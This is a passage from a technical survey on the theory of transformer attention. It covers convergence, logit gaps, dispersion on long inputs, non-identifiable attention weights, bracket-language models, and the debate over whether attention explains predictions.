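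On single-location regression, another of the tasks, training attention first left a test error of 0.43, while the three-phase plan and joint training both reached 0.01. The exception was a task where the model had to detect two symbols at once, for which Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads. Training attention alone gave an accuracy of 94%, the three-phase plan 93% and joint training 99%. They suggest that with several random heads, some output weights already favour a target symbol by chance, so attention gets a useful gradient from the start. If so, the order of training matters most in small models.

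### Convergence on any data

Most of the theorems in the table need carefully structured data. Sun, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Stochastic Training of Multi-Headed Attention and Understanding LoRA*, drop this requirement almost entirely. Their theorem holds for any finite dataset with bounded entries and for any number of heads. Training adjusts the key and query matrices while the value matrix stays fixed. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights that grows slightly faster than their square. Instead of plain gradient flow, Sun and colleagues analyse a version with continuous random noise:

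dT = −∇V(T) dt + √s dB.

Here T contains all the key and query weights, V is the loss including the penalty, dB is random noise, and s sets the noise level. Softmax weights never exceed 1, so the squared error stays bounded however large T becomes. The penalty therefore dominates far from the origin and pulls T back, while the noise carries T out of local minima. In the long run, T follows a probability distribution proportional to exp(−2V/s). When s is small enough, most of the probability lies where V is close to its minimum, and the expected loss ends up within any chosen ε of the global minimum.

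This takes time of order exp(1/ε)/ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies that expression by about 10⁴⁰. The theorem therefore shows that training eventually succeeds, but not that it does so in a practical amount of time.

It also does not determine which attention pattern training produces. Noise keeps the weights moving instead of settling at a single point, and several patterns may achieve a loss close to the minimum. The penalty keeps the best weights finite, so attention cannot be exactly one-hot. The other theorems can identify which positions receive the attention because they assume structured data.

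### Why logit gaps stay finite

Many of the theorems describe the limit of infinite training, in which softmax becomes one-hot. In practice, several things stop the logit gap from growing that far.

Gradients vanish as attention concentrates on one position. A position's attention weight a increases with its logit at the rate a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at a = 0.5, about 0.01 at a = 0.99 and 0.0001 at a = 0.9999. If the loss is proportional to the weight on the wrong positions, the logit gap between the correct and wrong positions therefore grows only logarithmically with training time, and training ten times as long adds 2.3 to it. With a squared error, which is flatter near its minimum, the same extra training adds about half as much.

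With weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, the gap eventually stops growing. Suppose, for example, that the gap g is the only trained parameter, there are ten positions, and training minimises the total attention weight on the nine wrong ones plus a penalty of (λ/2)g². As g increases, the pull towards a larger gap weakens roughly exponentially, while the penalty's pull towards a smaller one grows in proportion to g. The two balance at g = 5.1 for λ = 0.01, where the correct position gets an attention weight of 0.95, and at g = 7.1 for λ = 0.001, where it gets 0.993. Stronger decay therefore leaves more attention on the wrong positions, but in this example it does not change which position the head selects.

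Training may also stop as soon as the loss is low enough. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, give an exact formula for the gap at that point. In their task, every example in the input contains one of K orthogonal feature vectors of length 1, along with a number that depends on the feature. The model has to give the number that belongs to a queried feature, so it should attend to the examples with the same feature. If all features are equally common and training stops when the total loss reaches ε, the logit gap between matching and non-matching examples is

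log[(K − 1)(√(K/(2(K − 1)ε)) − 1)].

For ten features, this gives:

| Loss at which training stops | Total weight on the matching examples | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 4.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.987 | 6.5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9987 | 8.8 |

Each hundredfold reduction in the loss adds about 2.3 to the gap. A head whose training stops at a loss of 0.01 already follows the rule, in the sense that it gives most of the weight to the matching examples.

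In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) measured the spread between the largest and smallest logits in each attention head of two trained language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average spread was 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B, although individual heads ranged from 0.09 to 32.7. With a spread of 5.7, a head that can attend to all 4,000 tokens can give any one of them at most 7% of its attention. Veličković and colleagues suggest that the spreads are limited because the gradient vanishes once attention is sharp, and because any errors in the labels prevent the model's weights from growing without bound.

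They also prove that a wide spread requires large weights. The spread is at most

2 σ(Q) σ(K) ‖y‖ maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖,

where σ(Q) and σ(K) are the largest singular values of the query and key matrices, y is the vector at the querying position and the xᵢ are the vectors it can attend to. Most transformers rescale these vectors to a standard length before computing queries and keys, so the matrices themselves have to grow for attention to become sharper.

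### Features that training did not include

A head can also follow a rule on its training data and fail on new inputs of the same length. Deng and colleagues work out what their trained head does with new features. Let v₁ to v_K be the training features, and let v̄ be their sum, scaled to length 1. With g as the logit gap at the end of training, their result amounts to the key-query matrix

g(Σₖ vₖvₖᵀ − v̄v̄ᵀ).

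The first term compares the queried feature with the feature in each example. The second term removes the direction that all training features share, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

If the new features are orthogonal to all the training features, every logit is zero and the head attends evenly to all the examples, because the matrix contains nothing about those directions. But the head can also fail on combinations of training features. For example, replacing two training features v₁ and v₂ with (v₁ + v₂)/√2 and (v₁ − v₂)/√2 rotates the two axes by 45 degrees. If the query is the second new feature, the matching examples have a logit of g and the others 0, as in training, so the head retrieves this feature equally well. If the query is the first new feature, which equals v̄, all logits are zero and the head cannot find the matching examples.

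The rule "attend to the examples with the same feature as the query" therefore describes this head correctly on its training features, but not in general. Further training on the original features would not correct this, because increasing g leaves the zero logits at zero.

### Longer inputs

Most of the theorems in the table fix the length of the input before training starts. For any fixed length, a growing gap eventually brings the weights close to one-hot. If the gap stays fixed and the input grows, the reverse happens:

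| Number of positions | Weight of the top position at a gap of 7 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 13.8 |

Such a head can still work when its attention becomes somewhat less sharp. For example, a weight above 2/3 is enough when all value vectors have entries of −1, 0 or 1, and a gap of 7 gives that weight for up to 549 positions.

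Veličković and colleagues prove that this dispersion is unavoidable for softmax attention when the spread of the logits is bounded. If the logits of n positions differ by at most δ, every attention weight lies between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n, so all the weights go to zero as n grows.

A transformer can't avoid this by producing ever larger logits on longer inputs. The proof starts from a finite vocabulary, so the input vectors all lie in a bounded region. A feed-forward layer is continuous, so it maps a bounded region to another bounded region. An attention layer outputs weighted averages, which are no longer than the longest vector averaged. So after any number of layers, neither the maximum length of the queries and keys nor the largest possible spread depends on n. The argument also holds with sinusoidal position encodings, which are bounded, but not for a head that can attend only to a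 fixed number of nearby positions.

Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to report a property of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. On sets of this size, the head attended sharply to the largest item. As they repeatedly doubled the set size, attention approached an even split across the items. When they asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of a sequence of numbers, attention in its first block also became less concentrated as the sequence grew.

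With rotary position encodings, the gap can shrink as inputs get longer. This happens in the positional head that Urrutia and colleagues constructed.

The theorem limits the weight of each position but not the combined weight of a group, so a rule can still work on long inputs if it selects more positions as the input grows. In the induction head of Nichani and colleagues, doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the number of earlier matches, so their combined weight stays roughly the same. A rule such as "attend to the largest item" selects one position however long the input is, so the weight on that position must approach zero as the input grows.

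In the symbol-detection task of Han and Ghoshdastidar, a model can have a low average loss and still give wrong answers on rare long strings. They prove that a logit gap of ln(4d/ε²) brings the average loss down to ε. For d = 50 symbols and ε = 0.01, this gap is 14.5. In a typical long string, about one symbol in 50 is the target, so the target keeps nearly all the attention. But in a string with one copy of the target among two million other symbols, the target gets half the attention and the model outputs 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. In longer strings with a single copy, the model gives the wrong answer. These errors hardly affect the average loss because the training distribution has a mean length of 49 and almost never produces such strings.

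Hard attention would avoid this problem because it stays one-hot at any length, but Veličković and colleagues note that large transformers trained with it tend not to work well. Switching a trained softmax head to hard attention is also risky, because the wrong item may have the highest logit on larger inputs. Hard attention would then ignore the right item completely, while softmax would still give it some weight.

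They propose a milder technique, adaptive temperature, which they describe as ad hoc. It sharpens softmax when the model is used rather than during training. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens every gap between them. A head with a gap of 7 needs a temperature of about 0.5 to keep a weight of 0.99 on one position among 10,000. No fixed temperature works at every length, because it only replaces the spread δ with a larger constant. The temperature has to keep falling as the length n grows, roughly like 1/log n. The technique also has to leave some heads unchanged, since sharper attention would make a head that performs regression less accurate.

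Changing the attention function does not necessarily prevent dispersion. *SEMA* (2025) extends the dispersion argument from softmax to a broad class of other normalised attention functions, and cites evidence that linear attention disperses much faster than softmax. According to *SEMA*, dispersion also occurs in differential attention, a 2024 proposal that subtracts one attention pattern from another to cancel noise. The advantage of differential attention is that its weights can be negative, so irrelevant positions no longer need a minimum positive weight.

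The theorem does not apply to attention without normalisation, because one position's weight does not have to shrink when others are added. Long inputs can still cause errors, because small weights on many irrelevant positions add up, as they do in the erf predictor of Marion and colleagues.

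## Different attention patterns that compute the same function

A proof that training reaches one attention pattern does not rule out other patterns that would work as well, and these often exist. A head with many positions and low-dimensional value vectors can produce the same output from many sets of attention weights. Value vectors and feed-forward layers can also do some of the selecting that a person would expect attention to do.

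### One output from many sets of weights

Suppose that three positions have the one-dimensional values 0, 1 and 2, and that a head outputs 1. Each row of this table gives that output:

| Weight on value 0 | Weight on value 1 | Weight on value 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The first head seems to select the second position, and the last seems to avoid it. The three weights must satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the output. This leaves one free direction, which shifts weight from the second position equally to the other two.

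With n positions and value vectors of length d, the n weights satisfy at most d + 1 independent equations, so there are at least n − d − 1 free directions in which they can change without changing the head's output. Softmax weights are all positive, and a small enough step in a free direction keeps them positive. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses this count to prove that attention weights are not identifiable from the head's output when n exceeds d + 1. In BERT, an early transformer language model with value vectors of length 64, an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 free directions for each querying position.

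However, the steps may have to be very small. If the weights on the values 0, 1 and 2 are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is 0.03, and every other set of weights with this output gives the first position a weight between 0.97 and 0.985. No mixture of 1 and 2 can replace the value 0, because 0 is smaller than both. Brunner and colleagues mention one-hot attention as a possible exception to their result. In effect, their condition is that a one-hot pattern is the only one that produces its output unless the selected value vector is a weighted average of the others.

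Random value vectors with many entries rarely meet that condition. A vector cannot be a weighted average of others if its dot product with itself exceeds its dot product with each of them. For vectors of 64 independent standard Gaussian numbers, a vector's dot product with itself is about 64, while the largest of its dot products with 1,000 others is typically below 30. This problem therefore affects the nearly one-hot patterns in many convergence theorems much less than it affects diffuse patterns.

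Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and they call the rest effective attention. In the example, it is 0, 0.2 and 0.4 for all three rows of the table. These numbers reproduce the output of 1, but they do not sum to 1, and with other values some could be negative. They are also the same whether a head attends almost entirely to the second position or almost ignores it. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection, which gives "efficient" attention weights that are unique and still form a probability distribution.

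On Wikipedia text, BERT's effective attention was identical to its ordinary attention for inputs shorter than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as inputs grew longer. Many of BERT's middle-layer heads put a lot of weight on the token that separates sentences, but this peak disappeared in the effective attention. Clark and colleagues had earlier suggested that attention to this token generally does nothing, as one would expect of a sink with a near-zero value.

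### Weights that the head could actually produce

The argument so far uses only the values. But a head computes its weights from queries and keys, and *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that this rules out many alternative patterns. The logits for all n querying positions form an n × n matrix that is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) cannot exceed the length of the key vectors. An arbitrary attention pattern, however, may need a rank of n − 1.

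To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues sampled film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and, for each, constructed 1,000 alternative patterns that gave the same output as the trained head. Every alternative needed logits of a higher rank than the head could produce with keys of length 64. This does not prove that the original weights were unique, because randomly chosen alternatives are unlikely to have low rank even if some that do exist. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that weights become more identifiable as keys get shorter.

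They also tested transformers with value vectors of length 512 instead of 64. In theory, this makes the weights unique for inputs of up to 512 tokens. In a trained model, they were unique only up to about 380 tokens, probably because some tokens' vectors were close to combinations of others. Across ten text classification datasets, these models were generally about as accurate as standard ones or more accurate. On film reviews with keys of length 64, for example, they reached 87.7% accuracy and the standard model 80.3%, although the wider values also add parameters. Models can therefore generally have unique weights on such tasks without losing much accuracy, but unique weights may still not support the natural interpretation, as the example with tokens shifted by one place showed.

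A head must also work on more than one input. The weights in the second and third rows of the table give the same output for the values 0, 1 and 2, but if the last value changes to 5, they give 1.6 and 2.47. The weights would have to change with the values to keep the outputs equal. We therefore have to compare entirely different patterns on all of a task's inputs to find out whether they can solve it.

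### Bracket languages and the expected pattern

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for strings of brackets. (This paper is separate from the study of parity with intermediate steps.) Here, "myopic" methods are those that examine single components, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix.

A Dyck language consists of all correctly nested strings of brackets of k types. With round and square brackets, "[()]" belongs to the language and "([)]" does not. The depth of a prefix is its number of opening brackets minus its number of closing brackets, and a bounded Dyck language allows only strings whose prefixes never exceed depth D. The model reads a prefix and predicts the next bracket. In the training data, the next bracket is an opening one with probability q, except that it is always an opening bracket at depth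 0 and always a closing bracket at depth D. A closing bracket must match the type of the last unmatched opening bracket.

A programmer would solve this with a stack, a list that changes only at the top. The program puts each open bracket on top of the stack and removes it when its partner arrives, so the top item is always the last unmatched bracket. This suggests a readable selection rule, which is to attend to the last unmatched open bracket. After "([][]", a head that follows the rule attends from position 5 to position 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues reported such stack-like patterns in trained transformers in 2020, and Yao and colleagues supported them with a mathematical analysis in 2021.

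### Matched pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues prove that correct prediction requires a much weaker condition. They consider a two-layer transformer with a "minimal" first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. In the second layer, a normalisation step subtracts the mean from the attention output and scales the result to length 1. A feed-forward network then makes the prediction.

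Because of this rescaling, the denominator of softmax has no effect. We can treat each bracket's contribution as exp(s)v, where s is its attention logit and v its value vector after the mean is subtracted. For optimal prediction at every length, the contributions of a matched pair must cancel:

exp(s_open)v_open + exp(s_close)v_close = 0.

This must hold for every type and depth of the pair and for every closing bracket as the query, as long as at least one bracket is still open. The values do not depend on the query, so the gap s_open − s_close must not depend on it either. Wen and colleagues call this requirement on the gap the balance condition.

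For example, suppose one query gives the open bracket of a pair a logit of 1 and the closing bracket a logit of 0. Since e¹ ≈ 2.72, the pair cancels if the closing bracket's value is −2.72 times the open bracket's. A second query with logits of 4 and 3 also cancels the pair, because the gap is still 1. A third with logits of 0 and 0 would leave −1.72 times the open bracket's value in the sum. The condition fixes only the gap between the two logits in each pair, so the head can still attend more to some pairs than to others.

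Like the pumping lemma, a standard tool for showing that a simple machine cannot recognise a language, the proof that cancellation is necessary repeats part of a string arbitrarily often. Inserting matched pairs of brackets into a prefix must not change what the model predicts next. Let w be the sum of all contributions before the insertion and r the uncancelled remainder of one pair. After β insertions the sum is w + βr. If r is not zero, the direction of this sum approaches that of r as β grows, and the information in w about which bracket is still open disappears.

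For a two-dimensional example that omits the mean subtraction, let w be (1, 0) if a round bracket is open and (0, 1) if a square one is, and let r be (0.1, 0.1). The two normalised vectors are 1.41 apart at first, 0.63 apart after 10 inserted pairs and 0.01 apart after 1,000. A continuous feed-forward network must eventually give nearly the same prediction for both, although the correct closing brackets differ, so r must be zero. This part of the theorem assumes that every bracket's value vector is nonzero after the mean is subtracted.

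The converse requires more from the rest of the network. For any attention logits that satisfy the balance condition, Wen and colleagues construct value vectors and a six-layer feed-forward network that predict optimally at every length. They assume that the first layer's outputs for different brackets are linearly independent. The value vectors give each bracket type and depth its own direction, with opposite signs for opening and closing brackets. Matched pairs therefore cancel, leaving only the unmatched open brackets, and the feed-forward network picks out the deepest. The model still finds the bracket that would be on top of the stack, but after the attention layer.

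The converse also depends on the order of operations. A standard GPT layer adds the querying token's own vector to the attention output before normalising. Matched pairs cancel but still take up attention weight, so on long inputs the contribution of the unmatched brackets shrinks towards zero and the token's own vector dominates the sum. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that balance is no longer sufficient for perfect prediction at every length in this case, although a similar condition remains necessary.

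They also prove an approximate version for models that are nearly optimal on sequences of length N. In these models, the remainder of a matched pair is at most of order 1/N relative to the total contribution of a short prefix. But the theorem applies only when the loss is extremely low. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and q = 0.5, the shortest sequences it covers have 33 brackets, and the loss must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰ times a small constant. The loss must be this low because it is an average, and the proof requires accurate predictions on individual prefixes that almost never occur.

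### Brackets with uniform attention

If the key-query matrix is zero, all logits are equal, so the gap within every pair is zero and the balance condition holds. From this, Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention in both layers can generate a bounded Dyck language at any length. The transformer needs a causal mask and a starting token, but no position encodings.

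To find the depth, the first layer averages +1 for every open bracket and −1 for every closing one. The result is the depth divided by the number of tokens. The starting token supplies a constant divided by the same number, so normalisation can recover the depth. Without the starting token, a prefix and the same prefix written twice would give the same average. The second layer then averages signed vectors. For the prefix "([]", the open square bracket contributes a vector and its partner contributes the negative of that vector, so the two cancel. Only the round bracket's vector is left, so the next closing bracket must be round.

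When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention of trained models to be uniform, the models still predicted with over 99% accuracy. The uniform pattern doesn't reflect the bracket structure, but the model as a whole is simple to interpret because it counts open brackets and subtracts closed ones. A person would see this from the value vectors but not from the attention weights.

### What a single weight matrix can hide

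Wen and colleagues prove a related result about weight matrices. They consider any target transformer with L layers and a much larger transformer with 4L layers and random weights. With high probability, one can set some of the larger model's weights to zero and leave the others unchanged so that it closely approximates the target. This is a version of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that large random networks already contain good smaller ones. In the proof, two layers of the larger model approximate each layer of the target, and the remaining 2L layers, which can be at any depth, pass their input through almost unchanged.

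A single matrix is therefore not always enough to determine what a model computes. For any one matrix in the large random network, there are, with high probability, two ways of zeroing the network's weights that zero the same weights in that matrix but make the network approximate different target models.

The theorem applies only to networks pruned from random ones, with a modified normalisation step. The chosen matrix is uninformative because it can sit in an idle layer. The theorem does not show that training produces such networks, or that several matrices together would be equally uninformative.

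### Attention patterns in trained bracket models

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, training did not reliably lead to the stack rule. They used Adam to train transformers with two layers and one head per layer on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4. All models reached at least 97% accuracy on closing brackets, where only one answer is correct, but most of their second-layer attention patterns were not stack-like. The patterns also changed with the random initialisation, the position encoding and the learning rate.

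To measure the differences, they trained each kind of model from 40 random initialisations and computed the variation between pairs of attention patterns, which is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. They repeated the test on prefixes that can end with open brackets, with 30 initialisations for the minimal first layer:

| Training and test sequences | Standard first layer, with position encodings | Standard first layer, without position encodings | Minimal first layer | Random patterns |
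|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete sequences | 2.20 | 2.27 | 0.24 | 2.85 |
| Prefixes | 11.92 | 14.51 | 0.34 | not given |

The first row comes from a single string of 16 brackets. Two heads that put all their weight on different positions in almost every row of the pattern would differ by about 30. Random patterns spread their weight and differ only moderately, so a variation of 2.20, which is close to theirs, does not mean that the heads selected entirely different brackets. On prefixes, the differences were much larger because some models attended mostly to the current position and others mostly to the first.

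In further experiments with a slightly different layer design, the variation rose with depth. In three-layer models, it was between 0.06 and 0.23 in the first layer, where attention was nearly uniform, and around 25 in the third. For random patterns, it was 3.33.

Constraining the first layer made the learned attention patterns much more predictable. Wen and colleagues suggest that training under this constraint tends strongly toward particular patterns, even though their theorem allows many. The patterns still varied with how the first layer encoded type and depth, and most were not stack-like, so training can reliably produce a pattern that a person would not expect.

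These models had not learned a fully general method either. On sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, their accuracy was far from perfect. Among models trained on complete sequences, those that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate. Wen and colleagues added a penalty for changing the prediction when nested, fully matched brackets are placed in front of the input. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long sequences. Among standard models trained on prefixes, the violations did not predict which would generalise, but the penalty still helped. The penalty does not depend on whether the model attends to the last unmatched bracket, so a model can become more reliable without its attention becoming easier to read.

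Wen and colleagues claim only that readable patterns can be infrequent, not that they never arise. They also define "readable" narrowly. They count only stack-like patterns, though another simple rule might describe some of the others. Their criticism applies to conclusions drawn from a single component, and the uniform-attention model supports it well. They explicitly exempt research that analyses how the parts of a particular model work together.

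### Why the recovery theorems still hold

None of this contradicts the proofs that training recovers a rule, because in the models they cover, the rest of the network can seldom compensate when attention fails to select the relevant tokens. The two-layer model of Nichani and colleagues, for example, has no trainable value vectors to cancel irrelevant tokens and no feed-forward network to separate a mixture of tokens. If its second layer attended uniformly, the model could predict only how often each token occurs.

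Random token contents narrow the choice further. In the teacher–student task of Zhang and colleagues, the student's position-based weights aⱼ must reproduce the teacher's average for all contents at once. If V is the student's value matrix, V* is the teacher's, and the teacher applies no nonlinear function, an exact match requires

aⱼV = V*/K at the K relevant positions and aⱼV = 0 everywhere else.

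Unless V* is zero, every irrelevant position must have weight 0 and every relevant one weight 1/K. The recovered pattern is therefore the only correct one, even if the sequence has many more positions than the value vectors have dimensions. The alternative patterns that Brunner and colleagues describe don't work here because they change with the contents.

A recovery theorem can also hold when other solutions exist, because it describes training from a particular starting point. For example, Jelassi and colleagues prove that training recovers the groups of patches in their images, even though a transformer could classify the images just as well without learning the groups. Such a theorem no longer guarantees the outcome if training has more freedom or a different starting point.

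### Are mechanistic explanations unique?

Analysing the whole network avoids the problem of looking at only one component, but may still yield several explanations. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the parts that produce it, called a circuit, and the algorithm they carry out. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's own criteria single out one explanation, using networks without attention that were small enough to search exhaustively.

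One network with two hidden layers of three neurons computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that compute XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 ways to assign logic gates to a circuit's neurons that were consistent with the neurons' activity. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose states matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. For a match to count, changing a neuron's state had to have the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

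These counts overstate the number of fundamentally different explanations because they include circuits that differ by only one connection. But the two candidate algorithms use different intermediate steps, and both passed the test perfectly. In other networks, as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This fits the recovery theorems, where a more demanding task also left fewer solutions.

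Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation of a network must be unique. Several explanations may be acceptable if each correctly predicts what the network does and how to change it, just as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions from different basic quantities. But someone who wants to know which steps a network actually carries out would need stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

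In a language model, the choice of method adds to the problem. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on a standard task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct name out of two. Mahale varied seven settings of the search, using only options from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their connections. Mahale then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most to the behaviour and how widely the contributions are spread. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the second most common attributed it mainly to late layers.

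Part of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the searches found something real. The circuits also behaved differently, so they are not interchangeable accounts of one mechanism. The study covers only one model and one task, and it is better evidence that the methods are unreliable than that GPT-2 has many equally good explanations.

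Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined neurons in three language models with one to two billion parameters. One question was, in effect, who is the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each such question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set their activity to what it was when the model was asked only for the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

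Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full set changed the model's preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data. Finding two such subsets does not show that the model normally computes the answer in several ways, because many parts of a network that contribute little to finding the right answer may still be able to push it towards a wrong one.

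## What a learned attention pattern shows about the computation

People usually look at an attention pattern to find out how a model works. Suppose a head in a trained model nearly always attends to the previous token. To get from this observation to a claim about the computation, one needs three premises:

1. The head's attention concentrates on one or a few positions.
2. A stated rule selects exactly those positions.
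3. The model's output depends on what those positions carry.

The conclusion is that the model computes its output by that rule.

### Which premises the theorems support

The max-margin theorems of Tarzanagh and colleagues support the first premise. The theorem of Varre and colleagues also supports it. In their model, attention concentrates even though the task does not require it, so the premise can hold for a position that has no special relevance.

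The second premise needs a recovery theorem, such as the one by Wang and colleagues or the one by Nichani and colleagues. Each theorem covers the whole distribution of inputs that defines its task. Someone studying a language model has only the inputs they tried, and several rules may select the same positions on all of those inputs.

To support the third premise, a theorem about attention weights must also describe what happens to the attended vectors, unless the researchers fix that part of the model in advance. Wang and colleagues prove that their value matrix passes on the content of the named tokens, while Nichani and colleagues fix the output matrix so that it returns the attended tokens.

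Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. A selection rule specifies which positions a head reads, but not what the model does with them. A model with a head that attends to three particular bits could be computing their parity or their sum. A large model may also be able to reach the same answer through other heads, which the one-layer models in the theorems mostly cannot do.

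### Weight, contribution and dependence

Suppose a head has attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two positions, whose values are 0.01 and 5. Its output is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.009 + 0.5 = 0.509.

The first position receives nine tenths of the attention but supplies less than 2% of the output.

The direction of a value vector matters as well as its length. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate of the head's output, a long value vector along the second coordinate has no effect on the answer. A position can also contribute the same vector on every input, as some of the attention sinks studied by Fesser and colleagues do. Even if that vector is large, it cannot explain why the model's answers differ between inputs.

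The output can also depend on a position that contributes almost nothing to it. A token affects both the value and the logit at its position. If a small change to the token at position j alters its value by dvⱼ and its logit by dsⱼ, the head's output c changes by

dc = aⱼ dvⱼ + aⱼ(vⱼ − c) dsⱼ.

The second term arises because softmax weights must sum to 1. In the example, raising the first position's logit by 0.1 takes weight away from the second position and lowers the output by about 0.04, more than four times the first position's own contribution.

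A position that receives almost no weight can still affect a head's output if its content changes enough. For example, a head that attends to the largest item in a list gives the other items almost no weight, but if one of them grows past the current maximum, the head switches to it.

### When a position no longer stands for its token

In the first layer, the vector at position 5 represents the token at position 5. Each attention layer adds information from other positions. For example, if each of the first two layers replaces every vector with the average of itself and its left neighbour, position 5 holds equal parts of tokens 5 and 4 after one layer. After two, it holds 25% of token 5, 50% of token 4 and 25% of token 3. If a head in the third layer puts all its weight on position 5, a heatmap of its attention over the input words would highlight token 5, even though the head receives more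 of token 4.

The disentangled transformer of Nichani and colleagues avoids this confusion, but ordinary transformers do not.

Induction heads depend on tokens that an earlier head has copied to other positions. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested this in the language model Pythia 1B. The inputs were random tokens that contained a pair A B and ended in a second A, so the model should predict B. Xu removed the eight heads that attended most selectively to the previous token. None of them was among the model's induction heads, but accuracy on 2,000 inputs fell from 4.05% (81 correct answers) to zero. The result supports the expected dependence, though the model already failed on 96% of the inputs before any heads were removed.

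### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about interpreting attention weights began in 2019. It mainly concerned models with a single attention layer on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions.

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights should meet two conditions if they faithfully explain a prediction, that is, if they show why the model made it. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

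For the first test, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each word. They held the attention weights fixed when computing the gradients, which therefore leave out each word's effect on the attention logits. On IMDB film reviews, the mean rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Replacing the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately raised the correlation to about 0.65. On one question-answering task, the same change raised it from 0.17 to 0.84. They suspected that the BiLSTM caused the disagreement because every position in it can carry information from the whole text.

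For the second test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each input's attention weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. Predictions often stayed nearly the same in both cases. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was essentially the same. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception. Jain and Wallace think the predictions for these records depend on a few telltale words, so moving attention away from those words changes the prediction.

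In 2019, Serrano and Smith removed attention weights from trained text classifiers and checked whether the classifiers' decisions changed. Removing larger weights tended to have more effect, but gradient-based rankings often predicted the effect better than the weights' size did. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of how important an input is to the decision.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the definition of explanation. A plausible explanation gives a sensible justification for a prediction, whether or not the model reached it that way. A second explanation does not make the first one implausible.

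They also objected that Jain and Wallace chose the substitute weights separately for each input, without showing that any trained attention mechanism could produce them. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed learned attention by training them with uniform weights. On a set of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.960 with uniform attention and 0.964 with learned attention, so this dataset is a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. On the diabetes records, uniform attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

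They then trained eight models with different random seeds. On diabetes records with a negative label, the attention patterns already varied widely between seeds, so the substitute weights that Jain and Wallace had found there were less surprising.

Next, they trained an adversary, a complete model that learns to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. On IMDB, it scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. The average distance between their attention patterns was 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69. A real attention mechanism can therefore support the same predictions with a different pattern, although the patterns differed less than those Jain and Wallace found.

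Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The table shows its F1 scores on four datasets:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST (film reviews) | IMDB |
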